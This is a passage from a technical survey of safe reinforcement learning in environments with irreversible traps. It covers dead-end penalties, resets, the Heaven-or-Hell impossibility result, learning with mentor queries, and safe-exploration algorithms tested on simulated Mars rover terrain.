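where J_max is the expected cost of the best return from the worst state. The bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It also covers the very first return, although not reassuringly. If every step costs 1 and the best way home takes 100 steps on average from the worst state, the guarantee for finding the way home once is about a million times S²A steps, ignoring logarithms.

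Newer algorithms rely on the same assumption. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026), which learns by sampling plausible models, still requires at least one proper policy.

An agent can choose a poor route, or find none, if it simplifies the problem by treating the most likely outcome of each action as certain and then looking for an ordinary shortest path. At B, the most likely outcome of every step is to stay put, so this method would find no way home. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) cites a construction by Little and Thiébaux in which following the most likely path is exponentially worse than the best policy.

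### When no policy is sure to get back

If every policy has some chance of falling into a trap, no policy is proper. Every policy then has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to distinguish a policy that fails once in a million attempts from one that fails half the time. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) uses "dead end" for a state from which no policy can reach the target.

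Value iteration, the standard way of solving the equation for J, doesn't converge when there are dead ends, even if the agent can avoid them. It updates every state repeatedly until the values settle, but the cost at a dead end keeps rising. Methods that search outwards from the agent's current state can cope, because they drop dead ends from the plan as the cost rises.

One way to handle unavoidable dead ends is to assign them a finite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who has a concert ticket but forgot to arrange travel. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice.

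If the penalty applies only when the agent reaches a dead end, a state that can still reach the target may have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose the penalty is 100 and a state's only action costs 10.1, leading to the target 10% of the time and to a dead end otherwise. The state's expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, compared with 100 for a dead end. Raising the penalty doesn't always help. Kolobov and colleagues construct a case in which the action's cost rises with the penalty, so the state always costs slightly more than a dead end. They therefore let the agent give up in any state by accepting the penalty, which caps every state's expected cost at that amount.

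A second odd result occurs even with the cap. Suppose one action costs 1 and has a 50% chance of reaching the target and a 50% chance of a dead end, while another costs 3 and always reaches the target. With a penalty of 4 for a dead end, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent is indifferent between succeeding half the time and succeeding every time. That is reasonable if a manual reset really costs 4, but it is a problem if the designer made up the number to discourage failure. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects that it is unclear how the size of the penalty affects the resulting chance of failure.

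The other fix is an infinite penalty, for cases such as a lethal accident on Mount Everest. Every policy would then have infinite expected cost, so Kolobov and colleagues rank policies first by their probability of reaching the target. They break ties by the average cost of successful attempts.

This can make the agent far too cautious. If one route back to the start succeeds 99% of the time in 3 steps and another succeeds 99.1% of the time in 10,000 steps, the agent will always choose the second. With a finite penalty for failure, that choice would make sense only if the penalty were equivalent to more than about 10 million steps.

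The two repairs select the same policies once the finite penalty is large enough, but Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to find the threshold. A penalty of 500 was enough on all 21 planning problems tested, and the finite version was at least ten times faster to solve. Otsubo proposes a compromise that suits a robot better than either extreme. It sets an acceptable probability of failure, then finds the lowest-cost policy that stays within it.

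### Putting a price on a reset

Letting an agent give up for a fixed penalty is mathematically the same as adding an action that always reaches the target for the same penalty. Kolobov and colleagues use this equivalence to turn a problem with dead ends into an ordinary shortest-path problem. When the target is the start state, the added action is a manual reset.

Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, add a reset action to every state. This action has its own cost and always returns the agent to its initial state. The agent maximises its average reward per step. Because it can return from any state it can reach from the start, the best achievable average is the same from all of those states. Rens and colleagues advise using the method only for systems that can be reset at any time.

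Treating the reset as a single step with a penalty makes the MDP communicating, but not necessarily easy to learn. The reset can greatly reduce the diameter, but the penalty widens the range of rewards, and the regret bounds of Jaksch and colleagues grow in proportion to that range. An agent that could otherwise earn 0.2 per step at A loses 40 in reward if the reset actually takes 200 steps.

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), agents in simulated tasks with predefined resets were generally reset less often when the penalty for a reset was higher, even though they didn't choose when resets happened. In other versions of the tasks, agents could reset at any step. They often earned about as much reward per step as agents with predefined resets, and in a few cases they earned more. In *Learning to reset in target search problems* (2025), simulated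 searchers learned to wait longer before resetting when the target was further away, since a searcher that resets too early can't reach it.

Telrandhe and Sharma propose a scheduler that makes a similar choice for their robot arm, between attempting the task, repositioning the cube and requesting help. The scheduler's reward is success minus a weighted sum of costs, in which each request counts as one human intervention. So far they have reported results only for two simpler, rule-based schedulers.

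### Resets at a fixed rate

Sometimes the agent can't ask for a reset, and someone simply comes by from time to time. For resets that occur with probability ε at each step, Sharma and colleagues change the transition probabilities to

p̃(· | s, a) = (1 − ε) p(· | s, a) + ε ρ(·),

where ρ is the distribution of start states.

Any positive ε turns a trap into a state like B, where return is certain but may be slow. If resets come every 100,000 steps on average, an agent that goes to C earns only about 0.00003 per step. Because these resets also return the agent from B, going to C is better than going to B only when they come about every 100 steps or more often. With a reset on request, C is better as long as the reset takes fewer than 202 steps.

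Rare resets reduce performance most when the agent has to undo its success before it can practise again. Sharma and colleagues trained a standard algorithm with resets between 1,000 and 200,000 steps apart, and performance fell in both of their simulated tasks as resets became rarer. Changing how the algorithm updated its values largely fixed the problem for a running cheetah, but not for a fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish had to move away from the target before it could practise again.

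Resets can also help an agent that has no traps to escape. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, found that random resets sped up learning in an open grid world more than they sped up random search of the same grid. Resets at fixed intervals gave a larger peak improvement but worked over a narrower range of reset rates, so an engineer who doesn't know the best interval may do better with random timing.

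### How discounting hides delay

The value of a return policy that earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise equals its probability of success only without discounting. With γ below 1, it is the expected value of γᴺ, as in Krakovna and colleagues' reachability measure, where N is the number of steps taken and a failed return counts as zero. For B, with γ = 0.99, it is

0.01 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50.

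Someone who reads this as a probability would conclude that the agent gets stuck half the time, although it is certain to return in the end.

| Way back | True probability of return | Average time if it succeeds | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always three steps | 1 | 3 steps | 0.97 |
| B: 1% chance at each step | 1 | 100 steps | 0.50 |
| Always exactly 100 steps | 1 | 100 steps | 0.37 |
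| One attempt, then a trap if it fails | 0.5 | 1 step | 0.50 |

B scores higher than a return that always takes exactly 100 steps, even though both average 100 steps, because early returns raise the average of γᴺ more than late ones lower it.

This affects any method that blocks an action or stops an attempt when the value falls below a threshold, as Eysenbach and colleagues' early-abort rule does. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.9, the method rejects a certain return that takes 11 steps but accepts a one-step return with a 9% chance that the agent can never get back. If the threshold stays the same, a different γ lets different actions pass. B's value rises to 0.91 at γ = 0.999 and 0.99 at γ = 0.9999.

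The error is at least in the safer direction. Otsubo uses a discounted measure of failure equal to one minus this value, and proves that it never understates the true probability of failure and matches it only in the limit as γ approaches 1. If the values are accurate, a threshold of 0.9 therefore guarantees at least a 90% chance of return, but it may also rule out slow, reliable routes.

Learned values are estimates, and the guarantee doesn't cover their errors. It is also clearer to set separate limits on probability and time, as φ_K does. B, for instance, meets a 99% requirement only if the agent has at least 459 steps to return.

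## What theory guarantees when some mistakes are permanent

UCRL2's regret bound is proportional to the diameter, which is infinite if the agent can fall into a trap, so the bound then guarantees nothing. When such traps are possible, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, meaning a total loss that grows more slowly than the number of steps, unless the learner has some other source of information.

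### The Heaven or Hell problem

The proof needs only one decision, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns nothing. It can never leave either. There are two possible environments, which are mirror images:

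| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | Heaven | Hell |
| Second environment | Hell | Heaven |

Let p be the probability that the learner chooses action 1. It has observed nothing that differs between the environments, so p is the same in both. If the first step gives no reward, the best policy gets a total reward of T − 1 over T steps. The learner's expected loss is (1 − p)(T − 1) in the first environment and p(T − 1) in the second. These add up to T − 1, so at least one is (T − 1)/2 or more.

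Choosing at random therefore loses half the achievable reward in both environments, and any other rule loses more than half in one of them. By the same argument, if there are ten actions and only one leads to Heaven, every rule loses at least 90% in some environment. A longer run doesn't help, because the agent learns which action was right only after it can no longer use the information.

A rule against irreversible actions doesn't help either, because both actions here are irreversible and the rule would forbid them both. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which one action keeps the agent where it is, with a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a trap with no reward. The rule would now allow only the right action, but the agent can't tell which action is irreversible until it has tried one.

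### States that no policy can reach

States that the agent can never reach cause a milder problem. UCRL2 assumes that a state it has not visited might give the maximum reward. If no policy can reach that state, UCRL2 keeps trying to reach it, and its regret grows linearly.

Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, doesn't need to know which states are reachable. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Once that count exceeds roughly √(t/SA) after t steps, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, TUCRL plans as if that action will never lead from that state to one the agent hasn't visited. With ten states and ten actions, the threshold is 100 tries after a million steps and 1,000 tries after 100 million. Because the threshold keeps rising, TUCRL sometimes reopens a possibility it had ruled out.

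TUCRL's regret grows with the square root of T, and the diameter in its bound covers only the states the agent can travel between. The bound also allows for an early phase of linear regret of around D²S³A steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 100, that is 100 million steps.

Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger. The standard state space combines every taxi position, passenger position and destination, which gives 500 states, 100 of them unreachable. UCRL's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned the task. With the unreachable states removed, the two algorithms performed about equally well.

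They also prove a limit on every algorithm. Suppose an agent can earn 1/2 per step by staying put, or earn nothing while trying an action that has probability ε of leading to a state where it can earn 1 per step. If ε is zero, every try is wasted, but however many tries fail, the agent can't be certain that ε is zero rather than one in a billion.

The learner therefore has to compromise. If it keeps testing often enough to find a small positive ε in a reasonable time, its regret when ε is zero must grow faster than any power of log T. If it achieves logarithmic regret when ε is zero, it may suffer linear regret for a time exponential in the diameter when ε is positive. With a diameter of 100, that period could last on the order of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, steps.

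TUCRL's guarantee holds only if no policy leads from the start into a trap, so it doesn't cover the cube that can fall off the table. Fruit and colleagues leave open the case where the agent must eventually leave the start state and can never return, as with the sealed box.

### Assuming recovery, or not counting the disaster

The most common way around the impossibility is to assume that the agent can recover from every error, either because the MDP is communicating or because someone resets it. This assumption makes trial and error workable, but the resulting guarantees don't apply to tasks with traps.

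Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove that its regret is sublinear under a recoverability assumption, which they call unavoidable. Without that assumption, they prove only that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable from wherever it has ended up.

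This weaker property is called asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong version, which requires

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0,

where h is the agent's own history, V^π is the value of its policy and V* is the best achievable value after the same history. Their weak version requires this only on average over time. An agent can then make infinitely many bad mistakes, provided that they take up a shrinking share of its steps.

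Both versions ignore how the agent reached its current state. If the agent starts the Heaven or Hell problem considering the two environments equally likely, Thompson sampling sends it to Hell half the time. From the next step on, the agent is asymptotically optimal because every policy in Hell earns zero reward. Some definitions of regret for episodic tasks also ignore the agent's past. As Kosoy points out, they compare the agent with the best policy in the current episode and take its actions in earlier episodes as given.

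Asymptotic optimality can also require an agent to take fatal risks. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They assume that the true environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever. They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself.

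The proof starts from the fact that past failures never rule out a future success. Suppose the agent tries a course of action 100 times and then gives up on it. There is a computable environment that would have looked the same so far, but in which the 101st try brings maximum reward forever. To guarantee that it does well in that environment too, the agent has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after every further failure. If each try carries a 0.1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 1 in 22,000.

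An agent can avoid this outcome if it doesn't have to succeed in every environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give the example of a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either gives no reward until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or never gives any, and the agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. After a failed test at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the second action will ever give a reward at 1 in 103. Testing it again is then worth at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent stops exploring. It gives up asymptotic optimality, because the second action might have started giving rewards at step 101.

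### Supplying the missing knowledge

Knowing which action leads to Hell removes the problem. Many algorithms for constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises reward subject to limits on safety costs, start with this kind of knowledge. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses two algorithms that can learn unknown safety limits. Both need a policy already known to be safe, periodic resets, and an agent that can observe the safety costs.

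Someone also has to write the knowledge down as a formal specification, which Kosoy argues is hard because what people know about a task is often complex and partly intuitive. It may be easier to let the agent ask a person what to do when it needs to. In the Heaven or Hell problem, one question to someone who knows the way is enough.

An agent that asks its mentor for help at every step learns nothing it can use alone, but if it asks too rarely, it may not ask at the one decision that mattered. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor could certainly have avoided one. Any guarantee of avoiding catastrophe with so few queries therefore has to restrict the mentor's policy.

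### How an agent can learn from a mentor and stop asking

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can get nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, in an MDP with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. When the agent asks, the mentor shows which action it would take in the current state. The agent never observes its own rewards. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each continues from wherever its own actions lead. A mistake that leaves the agent permanently getting 1 less reward per step than the mentor therefore adds 1 to the regret on every later step.

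Their central assumption, local generalisation, is that advice remains useful in similar situations. Let s be the current state, s′ an earlier one, and π_m the mentor's policy. For the transition probabilities P, the assumption is

‖P(s, π_m(s)) − P(s, π_m(s′))‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

The left side is the largest change in any outcome's probability when the agent, in its current state s, takes the action the mentor chose in s′ instead of the right action. If L = 1, using the mentor's action from a state 0.001 away changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.1 percentage points.

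Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on how the state is described. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which would usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a bad measure of similarity. The agent must know exactly how far the current state is from relevant earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know L or the full description of the state. They compare knowing these distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

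The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn. The rule "place the cube carefully within x centimetres of the edge, and quickly elsewhere" defines a simple class because only x is unknown. Even with this class, an adversary that chose each state could keep placing the cube where the learner was unsure. So the proof requires either that the next state is not too predictable or that the class can be learned with a limited number of mistakes even against such an adversary.

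The proof then builds the agent in three reductions, each turning one kind of learner into another. A run of a million steps with one-dimensional states between 0 and 1, two actions and L = 1 illustrates the sizes involved.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** Start with a learner that predicts the mentor's action and then sees the right answer every time. Suppose it makes at most five mistakes, however long it runs. Now reveal the answer at random on only k of the T steps. The learner can repeat a mistake until an answer corrects it, so the expected number of mistakes rises to at most 5T/k. With k = T^(3/4), or about 31,600, that is 158 mistakes.

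2. **From predicting to avoiding catastrophe.** The agent follows a prediction only if the mentor has already shown it the same action in a state within distance 0.001. Otherwise it asks and stores the answer. A wrong prediction that it does follow changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.001, so the 158 mistakes add up to at most 0.158. Covering the state space with stored examples takes only about 2,000 extra queries.

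3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** The mistakes can make the agent's chance of being in any given set of states differ from the mentor's by at most about 0.158. In the worst case, that costs 0.158 of the reward at every step, or about 158,000 over the run. The 158 wrong actions themselves cost at most another 158.

A guaranteed loss of no more than 16% is modest for a million steps, but the guarantee improves with longer runs. If k and the distance threshold are adjusted to the length of the run, the same calculation gives 5% at 100 million steps and 0.5% at a trillion. The agent also asks on a smaller share of steps as runs get longer.

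The second reduction deals with permanent mistakes. The total expected damage has to approach zero as the planned run gets longer, not just the average loss per step as in an ordinary learning problem, because an agent that falls into Hell even once loses all later reward. The agent achieves this by asking for closer examples when it expects a longer run.

### Why high dimensions are a problem

Filling a line with examples 0.001 apart takes about a thousand of them, and filling a square takes a million. In n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues balance the number of examples against the damage from each mistake by setting the distance to T^(−1/(n+1)). Both regret and queries then grow as

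T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent is 3/4 in one dimension and 21/22 in ten.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Bound per step after a million steps | Bound per step after a trillion steps | Steps until the bound is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 100 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 28% | 10⁴⁴ |

A robot arm with six joints already has more than ten dimensions, because it needs six numbers for its joint angles and six for their speeds, and any objects it handles add more. For such a robot, the theorem shows that learning is possible in principle but gives no useful limit on how often a person has to help.

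Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which the agent can always recover, so traps don't explain the bad exponent. The present algorithm learns only by querying, so an initial set of recorded examples might reduce its need for queries. The algorithm also has to search a large set of candidate policies, and its designers say it isn't ready for practical use.

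### Other kinds of help

Earlier work by Kosoy places a different requirement on the helper, called the advisor, which must never take an action that destroys long-term value. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It takes an action by itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it lets the advisor act.

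The advisor must also have at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state. Even if it chooses poorly most of the time, the agent will still approach the best possible performance, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will match the mentor. With H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead, its regret grows as H^(3/4) and its number of requests as H^(1/4). For H of a million, that means a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 requests, ignoring constant factors. Those factors can be large, because the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5.

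*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) lets the learner specify a policy and request a rollout, which shows what happens when that policy runs. A rollout doesn't recommend an action, and producing one requires a way to run the policy without stranding the agent. In a large class of multichain MDPs, the paper's version of regret grows as √T, and the learner uses only about log T steps of rollouts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that the regret and the number of rollout steps both become linear in T in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

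In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) drop the assumption that the environment is an MDP. Their agent selects its world models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models, and tends to defer to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

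This makes the agent reluctant to cause any event that has never happened before. For any such event, like the robot driving into a river, the agent can form a model that matches the real world except that all reward stops once the event occurs. None of its observations contradict this model. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set and the agent values the event at zero, even if the designers never considered that hazard.

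The probability that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is how likely the model with the river is relative to it. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a β of 0.99995 keeps the risk to at most 5%. The agent is just as cautious about unprecedented events that would be good. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. But they measure performance from the agent's own history, as asymptotic optimality does, and can't say how long either result takes to hold. Computing the agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

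| | What the agent asks for | What the help must be like | Environments covered | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | An action | Always safe, sometimes optimal | Finite MDPs, finite list of hypotheses | Approaches the optimum |
| Maillard and colleagues | A rollout of a chosen policy | Able to run that policy | A large class of multichain MDPs | √T regret, but linear in the worst case |
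| Cohen and Hutter | An action | Trusted not to cause the catastrophe | Very general, but intractable | At least the mentor's, eventually, from the agent's own history |
| Plaut and colleagues | An action | From a known, learnable class of policies | MDPs with infinitely many states | Approaches the mentor's from the same start |

Plaut and colleagues don't formally require a safe mentor, but their guarantee offers little protection without one, because an agent that follows its mentor into Hell has no regret. Kosoy explicitly requires the advisor to be safe, and a single unsafe choice by the advisor can teach the agent that a fatal action is acceptable.

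A mentor who acts safely is easier to find than one who can spot every danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might never carry out a complicated, disastrous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins it. This is a reason for the agent to ask a mentor what they would do instead of relying on a supervisor to step in.

The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. If the mentor fails to respond 5% of the time and the agent then has to guess, 2.5% of agents in the Heaven or Hell problem end up in Hell, however well the algorithm chooses its questions. An agent that can safely wait for an answer should do so, but a car approaching a junction may not be able to.

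## Exploration limited to states with a known way back

An agent that can't ask for help can still avoid traps by visiting only states from which it already knows a way back. The Heaven or Hell problem shows that this is impossible if the agent knows nothing about its environment. Algorithms that explore this way therefore start with some knowledge, such as a few states known to be safe and a rule for predicting what a new state is like from its neighbours. They use this knowledge to gradually extend the region the agent may visit.

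### Safety levels and recall times

Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly. Its operator may call it back at any time, perhaps because fuel is running low, and it then has to get home and land. The state it must return to is the home state, s₀, and the moment of the call is the recall time, T. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

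E[probability of reaching s₀ from S_T] ≥ δ,

where S_T is the agent's state when the call comes. The average covers the agent's uncertainty about the environment, the chance outcomes of its actions, and the timing of the call. In a communicating MDP every policy passes, so the definition only matters if there are traps.

Moldovan and Abbeel usually assume that the call to return has the same probability, 1 − γ, of coming at each step. With γ = 0.99, it comes after 100 steps on average, and 99.3% of calls come within 500 steps. A policy that always drives a rover into a crater at step 500 is therefore safe at level 0.99, provided the rover could have returned from everywhere it went before that. The safety level provides little assurance about an agent that stays out longer than the designer expected.

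The guarantee also covers only a single outing. If an agent makes 100 independent outings, each at level 0.99, the guaranteed chance that it could return from all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To guarantee 0.99 for the whole series, each outing would need a level of about 0.9999.

### Why simpler definitions fail

A list of safe states isn't enough, as Moldovan and Abbeel's example of two policies with the same first action showed.

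The definition asks for one return policy that works well across all the environments the agent considers possible, taken together. It isn't enough for each environment to have a way back, because the agent may not know which way to take. Suppose the agent goes from S to B, and there are two equally likely environments. In one, the way back runs through U, and in the other it runs through L. If the wrong choice leads to a trap, the agent's chance of getting home is only 0.5.

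A third idea is to average the possible environments into one and check whether the agent can return in the averaged environment. Suppose the agent must climb a ramp to return, and the ramp is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. In the averaged environment, each attempt succeeds half the time, so the agent has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In reality, if the first attempt fails, so will all the others, and the chance of return is 50%.

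### The hardness theorem and the two-step method

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. In one of these problems, 3SAT, each clause in a list contains three statements, each a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true statement.

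The proof turns such a list of clauses into an MDP with home state D. The agent goes from D to S, and its route back passes through one state for each clause. From each of these, it chooses among three states, one for each statement in the clause, and can move on only if the chosen statement is true. The agent considers every combination of true and false equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when some combination satisfies all the clauses. Checking whether the agent has any chance of returning would therefore solve 3SAT.

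The printed construction has a small gap. The agent may also stay at D forever, which is trivially safe, so the proof shows only that a given outing is hard to check. The theorem about the existence of a safe policy follows if we remove the option of waiting at D.

The practical method replaces the exact safety condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. It uses the averaged environment, but adds a penalty for every transition the agent is unsure about:

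σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))],

where P is the uncertain transition probability, p is its average, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The calculation then has two steps.

1. **Find the way back.** Treat getting home as a reward of 1, add the penalties, and solve for the best return policy. Its value v(s) is never higher than the true probability of getting home from s.
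2. **Explore under a constraint.** Find the policy with the most reward and new information, subject to the condition that the expected sum of (1 − γ)v + γσ over the outing is at least δ.

The ramp shows how the penalty corrects the averaging error. Let q be the probability that the ramp is climbable. The penalty for each attempt is then −2q(1 − q), which is −0.32 for q = 0.8. In the averaged environment, the agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and otherwise tries again, so

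v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v, which gives v = 0.6.

The true chance of return is 0.8, so the method overestimates the risk of getting stuck as 40% instead of 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their experiments. The overestimate errs on the side of safety, but the agent will sometimes refuse outings that meet the required chance of return.

### Craters on Mars

The first experiments used a grid of squares with random heights from 1 to 5. The agent could go down any drop but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of adjacent squares. An ordinary explorer, which went wherever it expected to see the most new squares, often dropped into places it couldn't climb out of. The safe explorer refused some drops at first and took them later, once it had seen enough of the map to find a route back.

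The safety constraint increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered on randomly generated grids, which ranged in size from 10 by 10 squares (1,000 grids) to 40 by 40 (20 grids). Without the constraint, an agent can get stuck in a hole and uncover nothing more.

Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, which they divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The simulation ran for 15,000 steps with γ = 0.999. They measured the rover's progress by the fall in entropy, which is the uncertainty in its estimates of the terrain's heights.

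| Safety level | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied a level of 0.98 to the averaged environment, without the penalties, did just as badly. No policy met a level of 1.0. The results cover only one area, so they don't show how often a rover with a level of 0.70 would get stuck elsewhere. Planning was also slow, at 5.9 seconds per step, or about a day of computing for 15,000 steps.

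### Which home does the agent return to?

The definition keeps the home state s₀ fixed, but the published algorithm resets it to the agent's current state after every step, when the agent replans. Each plan therefore guarantees a return to the state where the agent made the plan, not to where the agent started.

At a level of 1.0 this makes no difference, because an agent that can certainly undo every step can retrace the whole journey. An earlier version of Moldovan and Abbeel's work used that rule in its grid experiments, allowing a move only if the known part of the map guaranteed a route back to the previous square.

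At lower levels, the risks can add up. If the agent used its full 2% risk allowance at each of 100 replannings, its chance of still having a route to the original start could fall to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. An agent that has fallen into a crater also gets a new home inside it, and can then explore the crater floor at a level of 1.0. Keeping the original home would make the guarantee apply to the original start, but the agent could still take a new risk each time it replanned, so ensuring that the rover can return to base also requires a limit on risk for the whole mission.

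### Growing a safe region from a seed

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) present the SafeMDP algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. It assumes that actions are deterministic and that the agent knows where each one leads. The agent doesn't know the safety value r(s) of each state, which must stay at or above a threshold h, but it can take noisy measurements of this value in the states it visits.

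The agent starts in a seed, a set of states known to be safe that it can travel between without leaving the set. It also relies on Lipschitz continuity, which means that the safety values of two states differ by at most L times the distance d between them. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown smooth function, turns the safety measurements into a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) on the safety value of each state s.

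Let Ŝ be the set of states the agent may currently visit. A new state can join if it belongs to all three of these sets:

- **Safe:** some state s′ in Ŝ has l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, so even the worst case allowed by the measurements is good enough.
- **Reachable:** one action takes the agent there from Ŝ.
- **Returnable:** some path leads from there back to Ŝ, passing only through states in the safe set.

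A map with five cells shows why all three are necessary. The cells lie in a row, one metre apart, and the rover can make these moves:

A ⇄ B ⇄ C → D → E → C

The move from C to D is a drop, and the only way out of D is through E and up a ramp to C. Let h = 0 and L = 1 per metre. The seed is A, where the rover can also stand still.

| Round | New lower bound | Cells classed as safe | Cells the rover may visit |
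|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1.2 | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | B: 1.5 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 3 | C: 1.5 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| 4 | C: 2.2, after more measurements | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | No change | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E |

In round 3, D has a worst-case value of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so it is safe to stand on. But the only way out of D leads through E, whose worst-case value is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The rover stays out of D until better measurements at C raise the worst case at E to 0.2. The rover then has to wait one more round for E because it can't reach E in a single move from A, B or C.

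SafeMDP takes its measurements at expanders, which are states where, judging by their upper bounds, a good measurement could enlarge the safe set. The agent goes to the expander with the most uncertain value. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the agent never visits an unsafe state. With the same probability, it needs only a finite number of measurements to find every state that any algorithm could safely reach given the accuracy of those measurements.

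### The rover with and without each rule

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a smaller part of the same Martian landscape, a 120 by 70 metre area divided into one-metre squares. The area had a hill the rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. The rover could manage slopes of 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 to leave a margin. Each method ran for 525 measurements or until the rover first attempted an unsafe move.

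| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| No returnability rule | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety rule | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| No preference for expanders | Stayed safe, but explored only a small area |

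Checking for a way back only helps if the agent is right about which moves it can make. The rover without a safety rule checked that it could return, but its map of possible moves treated Mars as flat, so it concluded that it could return from anywhere.

The settings in this experiment were less cautious than those in the proof. Turchetta and colleagues set the confidence intervals to about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If the model is right, a true value falls below such an interval about 8% of the time. They aimed for safety at each measurement instead of over the whole run, and say that Moldovan and Abbeel did the same. They also tuned the model to get safe and useful behaviour. The experiment therefore supports the rules about reaching and returning, but it doesn't test the theorem's probability guarantee.

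### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

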